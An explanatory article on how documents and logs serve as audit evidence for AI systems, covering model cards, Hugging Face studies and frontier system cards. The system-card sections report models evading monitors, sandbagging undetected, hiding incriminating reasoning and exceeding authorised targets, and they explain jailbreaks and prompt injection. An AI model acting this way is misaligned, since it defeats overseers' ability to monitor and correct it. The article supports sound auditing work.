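# Documents and Logs as Evidence in AI Audits

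## What an AI auditor is given to read

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and the auditor must justify the conclusion with evidence. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or a company's public promises. Regulators carry out some audits, companies pay specialist firms for others, and academic researchers do some from outside without an invitation. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions.

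AI auditors usually read the developers' documentation and the logs recorded while the system was built and used, as well as examining the system itself. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes "reviewability", a conception of auditability based on technical and organisational documentation and access to system logs. These records are often the only remaining evidence of past events, and they usually come from the party being audited.

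### Evidence for each claim

Financial auditors have dealt with that problem for much longer. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditing listed companies. Its *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts management. The evidence must be relevant to the claim, reliable and sufficient, and more of it does not make up for poor quality. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than the company, and when auditors obtain it themselves rather than receive it from someone else. Questioning the company's staff is never enough on its own. The audit manual of the Office of the Auditor General of Canada adds that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items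 considered individually.

It is hard to tell which records are relevant to a broad claim about AI. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it can't be checked. A claim that specifies all four may be found supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated exception is enough to contradict a claim about "every" action, but supporting the claim requires some assurance that no exception went unrecorded. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) applies much the same three verdicts to an AI companion, comparing the agent's descriptions of itself with its logs and source code.

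Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of the most capable systems. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest level they could rule out material deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues think public documents contain too little information for real assurance, since readers often cannot tell what the test conditions were or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

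### Two families of records

The table lists seven kinds of record. People write the first four, and machines produce most or all of the other three. An AI agent, mentioned in the sixth row, is a system that takes actions such as sending email on a user's behalf. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

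| Record | What it is | Who makes it, and when | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A structured description of a dataset: why and how its creators made it, what it contains, how others may use it | The dataset's creators, from planning to maintenance | Developers choosing data |
| Model card | A short structured description of a model's purpose, data, test results and limits | The model's developer, ideally at each release | Organisations deciding whether to use the model |
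| System card | A longer report on a model together with its safeguards, safety tests and conditions of use | The developer, usually at release | Customers, researchers, the public |
| Technical file | The full set of technical documents that show a regulated product meets the law | The provider, before sale, with later updates | Regulators and outside assessors |
| Operating log | A time-ordered record of events | The running system, automatically | Operators and investigators |
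| Agent trace | The linked log entries that belong to one task of an AI agent | The agent's software and the services it calls, step by step | Engineers and investigators |
| Training record | The data, settings and saved copies from which a model emerged | Engineers and their software, during training | The developer's staff, and auditors with special access |

Datasheets came first, and Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed them in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions follow a dataset from motivation through collection and labelling to maintenance. Creators are supposed to read all the questions before collecting data, when they can still change a bad plan, and to answer them without automation, because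 much of the purpose is to make them reflect. An auditor can therefore learn from a datasheet what the creators believe about where the data came from and which groups of people it covers. Gebru and colleagues explicitly did not intend it as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

Model cards apply the same thinking to the finished model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page document giving a model's intended and unsuitable uses, the choice of test data, and results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as older men. The proposal was a response to cases in which commercial face-recognition systems failed darker-skinned women and the errors came to light only after release. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the label "smiling" was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups,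 which a single average would have hidden.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that standardisation could prevent misleading cards any time soon. Cards can also be incomplete. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found that developers write mainly about capability and reliability and tend to overlook fairness.

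System cards exist because a model is usually only one part of a product. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta reasoned that an image classifier may help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out much of what matters to users. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, therefore called for an overview of a system's components, their interactions and the data each one uses. Developers of large language models later adopted the name for the long safety reports they publish with a new model.

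Standards for such documents are still being developed. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) cover datasets and models in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. They leave whole systems to future work because they consider practice at that level less mature.

The technical file is a legal document that outsiders rarely see, and its contents depend on the law that applies. There is no practice to report yet for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act because, according to Zhao, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

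Documents and configuration files can show what a system was supposed to do or could do, but only a machine record of the run can show what it did. In an example that Zhao constructed, a log entry for an email contains the agent's name and version, the user, the recipient, the time to the second, a reference to the permission for sending, and a hash of the attachment. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the attachment, and it changes if any part of the attachment changes. The entry also includes an identifier that lets an auditor link it to entries in other systems, such as the mail server's log, and these linked entries make up the trace. However, a log contains only the kinds of events that an engineer decided to record.

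Training records support traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system was built or how it behaved. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, includes proposals for what these records should contain. One company, Audit AI, suggested including at least what another engineer would need to train the model again: the dataset, the model's design and settings, its starting values, the training schedule and the random number seed. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters made during training. Proposals for how long to keep records ranged from three to seven years after a system's retirement.

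### Four questions for any record

Four questions apply to each record in the cases that follow. Is it complete? Does it describe the system in use? Could someone have altered it? Can the auditor check it against the system?

A document can be accurate but incomplete, like a test report that gives correct figures for men and none for women. Financial auditors test for both accuracy and completeness. They trace entries in the books back to real events. They also start from outside evidence, such as a customer's confirmation, and look for the matching entry, because reading the books alone won't reveal a sale that was never recorded.

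Software changes faster than its documentation. The second sample model card by Mitchell and colleagues covered versions 1 and 5 of a classifier of abusive comments. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such terms more equally. An auditor who judged one version by the other's card would be badly wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Amironesei and Dunietz want any document an organisation presents as current to match the latest version.

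A record has integrity if nobody has changed, cut or added to it since its creation, and it is authentic if it really comes from the source and system named on it. Hashes and digital signatures help verify both. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, a tightened financial auditing rule requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to them (PCAOB, 2025). This includes testing whether the company changed the information or testing its controls over it. An intact log can still be incomplete, because these checks don't detect events that the system never recorded.

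How much an auditor can rely on documents and logs usually depends on whether the auditor can repeat the work they describe. Financial auditors call repeating a company's procedure themselves "reperformance". In an AI audit, this means running the system, which requires access, a copy of the right version and suitable test cases. Without these, an auditor can only compare records with each other, and agreement between them is weak evidence if they all come from the same team.

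### A worked example: screening CVs

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads CVs and decides which applicants get an interview, and says it makes errors equally often for men and women. This statement is ambiguous because an error can be either rejecting a qualified applicant or advancing an unqualified one. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 200 in each group are qualified (the numbers are invented). Among the men, the tool rejects 20 qualified applicants and advances 80 unqualified ones. Among the women, it rejects 60 qualified applicants and advances 40 unqualified ones. The vendor's statement is true, since the tool makes 100 errors in each group, a rate of 10%, but it wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men.

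The auditor might learn from the model card that version 3 has a 10% error rate for both sexes and that the vendor intends it for office jobs. The card commits the vendor to that version, error rate and purpose, but the auditor would still need to find out which errors the vendor counted, whose CVs it used, and whether the employer runs version 3 with the same cut-off score.

A test report, the vendor's full account of one round of testing, should contain the counts, which the auditor can use to uncover the gap above and to judge how precise the error rates are. If the vendor tested only 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women and the tool wrongly rejected five of each, the true rates could differ by about 12 percentage points in either direction, at the usual 95% confidence level. A harder question is who decided which applicants were "qualified". If past hiring managers who undervalued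 women made those decisions, a tool that copied their judgement would appear to make almost no errors.

Some vendors have no such report. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, audited makers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024 and published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Out-Law News reported that one provider had never formally assessed accuracy and relied on its tool being "at least better than random".

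The employer's operating log can show which version of the system ran on real applicants, what cut-off it used, and who advanced. With the invented numbers, it would show 260 men and 180 women advancing, which is a good reason to look further. It cannot show the error rates, because the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. The log also may not record applicants' sex. The ICO found providers inferring it from names or application details, and judged these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias.

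In a direct test, the auditor feeds CVs to the tool, commonly identical CVs under different names, as in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran paired tests for gender on 13 language models, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap, so a result for last year's model is a poor guide to this year's. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that outputs also shift with the wording of the prompt, and cites an audit in which ties and the order of candidates had effects as large as the demographic ones. In tools that summarise CVs, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that the factual parts were stable and the bias was concentrated in the evaluative remarks, so a test that checked only the factual parts would miss it.

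Name-swapping also doesn't quite test the vendor's claim, because it shows whether the name changes the outcome but not whether the outcome was right. A tool that marks down career breaks would treat both versions of every CV alike and could still wrongly reject more women, if more of the qualified women had taken breaks. To test the claim, the auditor would need fresh CVs from men and women, assessors who judge the applicants' qualifications without knowing their sex, and the tool version and cut-off recorded in the employer's log. The ICO's auditors listed no such test among the key elements of their method, which were desk reviews of policies, interviews with staff, and documents such as system specifications.

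## Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. The site has the largest public collection of models, and therefore of model cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models. Each model has its own repository (a folder of files with a version history), and the site displays the repository's README file under the label "Model Card". Hugging Face offers developers a template and training material, but *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reported that it did not check the file's contents when a developer published a model.

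Auditors have an unusual advantage with model cards on Hugging Face because they can usually download the model too and test what its card claims. Most research on these cards has only counted what they contain.

### Counts from 2022 to 2024

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known count, found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022 (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used a program to identify the sections in each card by searching for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

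| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model but said little about how well it worked. The researchers found performance figures in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards.

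Keyword searches can also overcount, because some headings have nothing under them. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 378 cards from July 2022. In 31% of the cards, a heading for intended use had no text below it. In 21.6%, the model details section had content that didn't match its heading. One card (0.3%) included ethical considerations.

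Bhat and colleagues asked whether calling a README a "model card" changes what developers write. They used 22 yes/no questions to assess 132 documents, including 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models and 30 GitHub READMEs that weren't labeled as model cards. On average, these two groups contained similar information. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias, and 44% simply described the model as an implementation of a linked academic paper. Cards that companies published, or that GitHub developers had chosen to write, covered more.

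Pepe and colleagues (2024) examined 159,132 models and found little disclosure of training data, possible biases or licences. Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2026) have since tracked the same disclosures over time in *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use*. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 dataset cards and found that 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every section that the site's community suggests, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets nobody had downloaded.

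Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether fuller cards increase a model's use. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, spending 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

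Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. Downloads of the other 26 rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in their control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second upload and would have affected the control models too. The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users, and it didn't test whether users of the better-documented models made better choices.

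### Cards in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report very different amounts of information in the cards, mainly because they sample different models. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) covers the 500 most downloaded models for sorting text into three classes of sentiment. Four people graded each card on all 39 elements of Hugging Face's template. They found that 96% of the cards had no information about bias, risks and limitations, and that training data was disclosed for only about 15% of the models.

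Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 cards and found much better documentation. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, although often superficially. Mamirov and colleagues don't explain how they picked the cards, so these figures shouldn't be read as progress since 2022. They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A program that searches for a few standard headings will miss many of these sections, so automatic counts can be too low as well as too high.

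Even good model cards tend not to cover what happens after a model's release. Puhlfürß and colleagues examined ten cards, five of which earlier studies had singled out as good examples. All ten described the data, training and results, but none explained how the developer would keep checking the model's accuracy after release.

The largest recent study used AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what a model consists of and depends on, such as its version, datasets, licence and links to source code. The idea comes from software, where companies use similar lists to find which of their products contain a vulnerable component. For the study, Erfan and colleagues ran an open-source generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator reads the repository, fills in the fields it can, and scores the result's completeness out of 100.

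To calculate the score, the generator divides the fields into five categories and finds the share of fields present in each. It multiplies each share by the category's weight and adds up the points. It then takes off 5% to 25% if too many important fields are missing. The table applies the weights to the average shares.

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
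| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

After penalties, the mean score was 54.31. Every model gets the first 20 points automatically, because the required fields are items such as the name of the file format and a serial number, which the generator supplies itself. The mean therefore doesn't show that the models were half documented. The 19.51% for model-card documentation is more relevant to an auditor.

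Even that figure depends partly on the tool that generated the bills. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 bills. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had read model cards and found intended-use text in a fair number of them, so the generator probably failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The fields it does extract are more informative: 73% of the bills named a licence, 39% a dataset, 17% technical limitations and 10% a safety-risk assessment.

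### Why the scores measure completeness

Nearly all the bills (99.99%) had a description field, but the field contained more than placeholder text in only 211 of them (0.22%). Erfan and colleagues found this with an extra check, and they warn users not to treat the existence of a bill as evidence that it is complete.

A more basic problem is that a false statement earns as many points as a true one. Suppose one developer tests a model and reports 80% accuracy, and another reports 95% without testing anything. Both get full marks for filling in the field. A third developer, who also ran no test but leaves the field blank, scores lower than the one who made up a number. Licences are scored the same way. Meta's Llama models come with Meta's own licence terms, but a developer who adapted one and wrongly labelled the result with a standard open-source licence would still get credit for naming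 a licence.

Researchers count how many model cards include a given piece of information because its presence is much easier to judge than its quality. Bhat and colleagues first tried to rate how well each document described things such as a model's scope, but the raters disagreed too often. The researchers switched to yes/no questions about whether the information was there, knowing that the answers would not show whether it was correct. Even then, they needed three rounds of testing and revision to get acceptable agreement.

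Language models can make somewhat finer judgements. In a second part of their study, Mamirov and colleagues built a program that searches public sources for documentation of a model and gives the results to three language models. Each one labels a topic as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. This method can penalise a vague sentence about safety, but the language models are given only documents, so a detailed but false account of a safety test would score well. The total score also depends on weights the researchers chose. They gave 4 points out of 100 to hallucinations and only 1 to the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

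### Checking cards against the models

Checking whether a card is true requires evidence from outside the card. Kadasi and colleagues ran the 500 sentiment models in their study on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial text. They report that about 88% of model authors overstate performance in their cards.

That figure covers only one type of model, and a gap between a card's score and a retest's does not by itself show dishonesty. A model that scores well on film reviews may do worse on tweets, and both results can be correct. An auditor would want to repeat the developer's test first, on the same data and model version. The incomplete cards make this difficult. When a developer doesn't disclose the training data, a tester can't tell whether it included the test examples, which would inflate the model's score.

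A model's popularity is a poor substitute for testing it. Kadasi and colleagues tested models before any further training and found a correlation of at most 0.27 between download rank and performance, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Users sometimes check cards too, by following the instructions. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. In seven threads, users discussed trying to reproduce the reported benchmark results, and 29 threads dealt with example code. One user ran the code exactly as the README gave it and got an error. Auditors can use these complaints to decide where to look, but not to estimate an error rate, since people rarely start a thread to say that everything worked. Running the example code takes minutes, and if it fails, the card may describe a different version of the model or its supporting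 software.

Licences and parent models need other checks. Many models on the site are adapted from a "parent" model, whose licence may restrict what others can do with them. Pepe and colleagues' 2024 study looked for conflicts between the licences of Hugging Face models and those of GitHub projects that reuse them. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) cites other research on "license drift" between the two sites. Comparing declared licences can reveal a conflict between them, but it won't reveal that the model's licence was wrong from the start. To check that, an auditor has to trace the model to its parent and read the parent's terms. If the card might name the wrong parent, the auditor can compare the two models' architecture and parameters.

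### Prompting developers to write more

Bhat and colleagues concluded from their survey that developers treat documentation as an afterthought, and they built a tool called DocML to change this. It works inside the notebook software that many data scientists use to write code. A side panel shows the sections of a model card, with explanations and links to good examples, and a warning appears if the developer exports a card with empty sections. The tool also links sections of the card to the code they describe, so a developer who changes the training code can find the text that needs updating.

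The researchers tested DocML on 16 people, half of whom worked without it. Each participant received a notebook and a poor model card, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card. The researchers didn't tell participants that they had planted three errors, where the card contradicted the notebook about the software library, the training settings and a feature of the data.

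Three of the eight people with DocML added a section on ethical considerations, and nobody in the other group did. But the tool did not help them find errors. In total, the group with DocML corrected 9 of 24 planted errors and the group without it corrected 10. The links made it quicker to find the relevant code, and most DocML users kept the card and the notebook's own notes consistent, while most of the others changed only one of the two.

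The study had 16 participants in a one-hour session, so small differences mean little, and the DocML users were still learning the tool. The result is still consistent with what DocML does, since it can detect an empty section automatically but a person has to compare the text with the code.

### Cards written by machine

Another approach is to have a language model write the card. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), Liu, Jin and colleagues assembled CardBench, a collection of 4,829 model cards with the research papers and GitHub READMEs they refer to. They also built CardGen, a program that uses a language model to answer 31 questions about a model from those documents. For each question, the language model first predicts which sections of the paper and README are relevant, then drafts an answer. The program searches for passages similar to the draft, and the language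 model writes the final answer from those passages.

For each of 50 models, human raters compared the original human-written card and seven generated ones, each from a different language model. The best results came from Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model now far behind the state of the art.

| Quality | Human-written card | Card by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 |
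| Quality of references | 6.13 | 6.75 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 |

The figures appear to be average ranks, with 8 the best, because the eight cards' averages for each quality add up to 36, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8. The human-written cards ranked near the bottom for completeness and narrowly first for accuracy. Ranks don't show how many statements in each card were wrong, and a short card contains fewer statements that could be wrong. Liu, Jin and colleagues say that all the language models invented some facts or references.

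Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but even a perfect summary would repeat any errors in its sources. Liu, Jin and colleagues point out that papers and READMEs may contain overstated claims, which a generated card will repeat. Agreement between the card and the paper is therefore not independent evidence that a claim is true.

A generated card of this kind is fuller and easier to read, but it is not better evidence about the model, and in one respect it can be worse. When a developer leaves the limitations section blank, an auditor learns that the developer has not addressed limitations there and can ask why. If a language model fills the section with plausible text, the auditor may assume that the developer considered the limitations and stands behind the text.

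Information that software records automatically doesn't depend on the developer's memory or writing. Of the 639 environmental-impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 appeared to come from automatic model-building tools, which can track emissions during training. The measurements could still be wrong, and the owner could edit them afterwards. Some newer generators of AI bills of materials extend this idea. Erfan and colleagues describe one, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed bill during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and computing environment. An auditor could use a hash of the finished model to check that the file on the website is the one the bill describes.

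## System cards from frontier AI developers

Most developers of the most capable ("frontier") models don't offer them for download, so an auditor usually can't test the developers' claims as freely as claims about a model on Hugging Face. The main public evidence is the system card, which can be very long. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the assessment of the most severe risks begins on page 71.

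### Reading the card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. It launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, but the earlier card is worth studying because OpenAI has corrected it several times and listed the changes. The table covers four of the card's main claims. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and a prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page.

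| Claim | Evidence | What OpenAI tested | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra handles harmful requests at least as safely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Difficult conversations representative of hard cases in real use | The model without the product's other safeguards | No, the test set is internal |
| It resists jailbreaks better | Attacks written by other AI models, some of which adapt to Astra's answers | The model without the product's other safeguards | Only with different attacks, and normally against the full product |
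| It resists prompt injection better | It withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% | OpenAI's automated attacks, with separate tests by the security firm Gray Swan | Partly |
| It is better aligned, meaning that it keeps more closely to what people intend and permit | About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol | A simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks | No, the tasks are internal |

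The jailbreak comparison favours Astra, the new model, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores for those models were therefore expected. The results show that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but new attacks designed for Astra could work better. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used in training. In a harder test, the attackers could make many attempts, and Astra passed only if it withstood all of them.

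The failure rate on prompt-injection attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. OpenAI used the same family of automated attackers to train and test the model, so the rate for other kinds of attack could be higher.

The alignment result is the hardest to assess because fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. An auditor would still want people to read a random sample of the unflagged tasks and estimate how much misbehavior the monitors had missed.

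OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. How low Astra's true rate must be depends on the number of trials. If there were 100, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

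The card contains very little about some other subjects. Its section on data and training describes the training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

### Which version, and with which safeguards

A system card can contain results for several versions of a product. OpenAI ran the tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to measure the model's own behaviour, but ran the tests for users under 18 with the relevant protections on. A reader therefore can't combine the two sets of scores to assess ChatGPT as a whole. The scores for older models may also come from later versions than those OpenAI first released, so they can differ from the scores in those models' own cards.

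The card itself has changed too. On 22 September, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. Anyone relying on the original scores had been using wrong figures for up to 19 days. The change log entry includes neither the old scores nor the new ones. The same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so the card now has two sets of results for those tests. It also added appendices on two other models and, a week later, one on a line of AI agents.

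An auditor should save a dated copy of any card. Outside archives can help detect changes that a developer doesn't list. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps hashes of successive versions of OpenAI's older GPT-5 card. It recorded a change on 5 September, which it judged to affect only links and navigation.

Anthropic's cards raise a similar problem because the company sells the same model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and two days later corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. For a test involving biology or hacking, the wrong name could mislead readers about what the public version would do.

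Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the current model, gives a score of 76.3% on a cybersecurity test, but the label shows that this is Mythos's score. When a Fable user's request triggers the cybersecurity safeguards, most Claude applications pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the Fable scores don't describe. According to a footnote, each company's score on this test is based on different tasks, which makes the comparison with OpenAI's 61% much less useful.

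### What outside testers add

Developers now give some outside organisations access to models before release. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the independent tester SecureBio has published its own account of the biological tests, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

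SecureBio tested several variants with the same underlying parameters but different safeguards. In one test, it asked the model to help get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to detect dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout the testing.

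This is good evidence that outside testing can change a product. Test results also need to name the configuration as well as the model, because "GPT-6.2 Astra" refused between none and all of the requests depending on how it was configured. Someone who tested only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals. That weakness matters if an attacker gets past the filters or OpenAI disables them for a trusted customer.

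Outsiders can't reproduce some other results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results collected from seven academics. Using unpublished results is helpful because the model can't have memorised them. But 21 results is a small sample, and readers have to trust OpenAI's account of the test. One way to check that account would be to let an outside tester examine the questions in confidence.

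Repeating the tests wouldn't settle every claim, because developers also have to decide what the results mean. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical review of Anthropic's latest system card, describes an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic didn't specify what result would have crossed it.

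Mowshowitz also disagrees with Anthropic about another threshold, on AI autonomy, and cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Neither side can settle such a dispute by rerunning a test. In Zhao's terms, the claim has no agreed rule for reaching a verdict.

### Audit cards

Readers also need to know how much independence a tester had. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper proposed that every evaluation report should come with a structured description of the evaluation itself. They based the proposal on published research, interviews and an analysis of governance frameworks. An audit card covers six subjects:

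- who the auditors are, including their expertise and any conflicts of interest
- what they set out to evaluate, and what they left out
- the methods they used
- the access, time and other resources they had
- how they protected the process from interference
- how others can review or challenge the findings

Staufer and colleagues then looked for this information in existing evaluation reports. Most reports left out important parts, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model. The researchers also found that most regulations and frameworks gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation.

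The missing details can change what a result means. An independent laboratory's finding of no dangerous capability is much weaker evidence if the laboratory had three days and a model version that refused most of its questions, or if the developer could veto publication. SecureBio's report already contains some of what an audit card would require. It gives the dates and model variants, notes that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, and states that SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio also reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a reporting standard for outside evaluators.

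An audit card has the same weakness as a model card, since its writer could leave out a conflict of interest or describe it misleadingly. But some entries are easier to check. For example, the developer and the tester both know when access began, so a false date would go uncorrected only if both stayed silent.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions have compared disclosure across companies since 2023. Their index has 100 indicators covering how a company built its main model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reported an average score of 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM had the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, 14 each.

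The drop from 58 to 40 doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed, because the later edition was the first to change the original indicators (Stanford University, 2025). The researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A fair measure of the trend would apply the same indicators to the same companies in both years.

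The index is more useful for showing what companies choose not to disclose. They were least open about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may be asking for this information before they buy, but four companies are too few to establish that.

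The scores may also depend on who wrote each report. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and IBM, reported on their own models. Stanford CRFM wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A participating company can address each indicator directly, while outside researchers can only give credit for information they find.

### Late and missing cards

A card must also be published in time to be useful. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would publish reports on all significant new public models, and many made further transparency commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Two releases in spring 2025 tested those promises.

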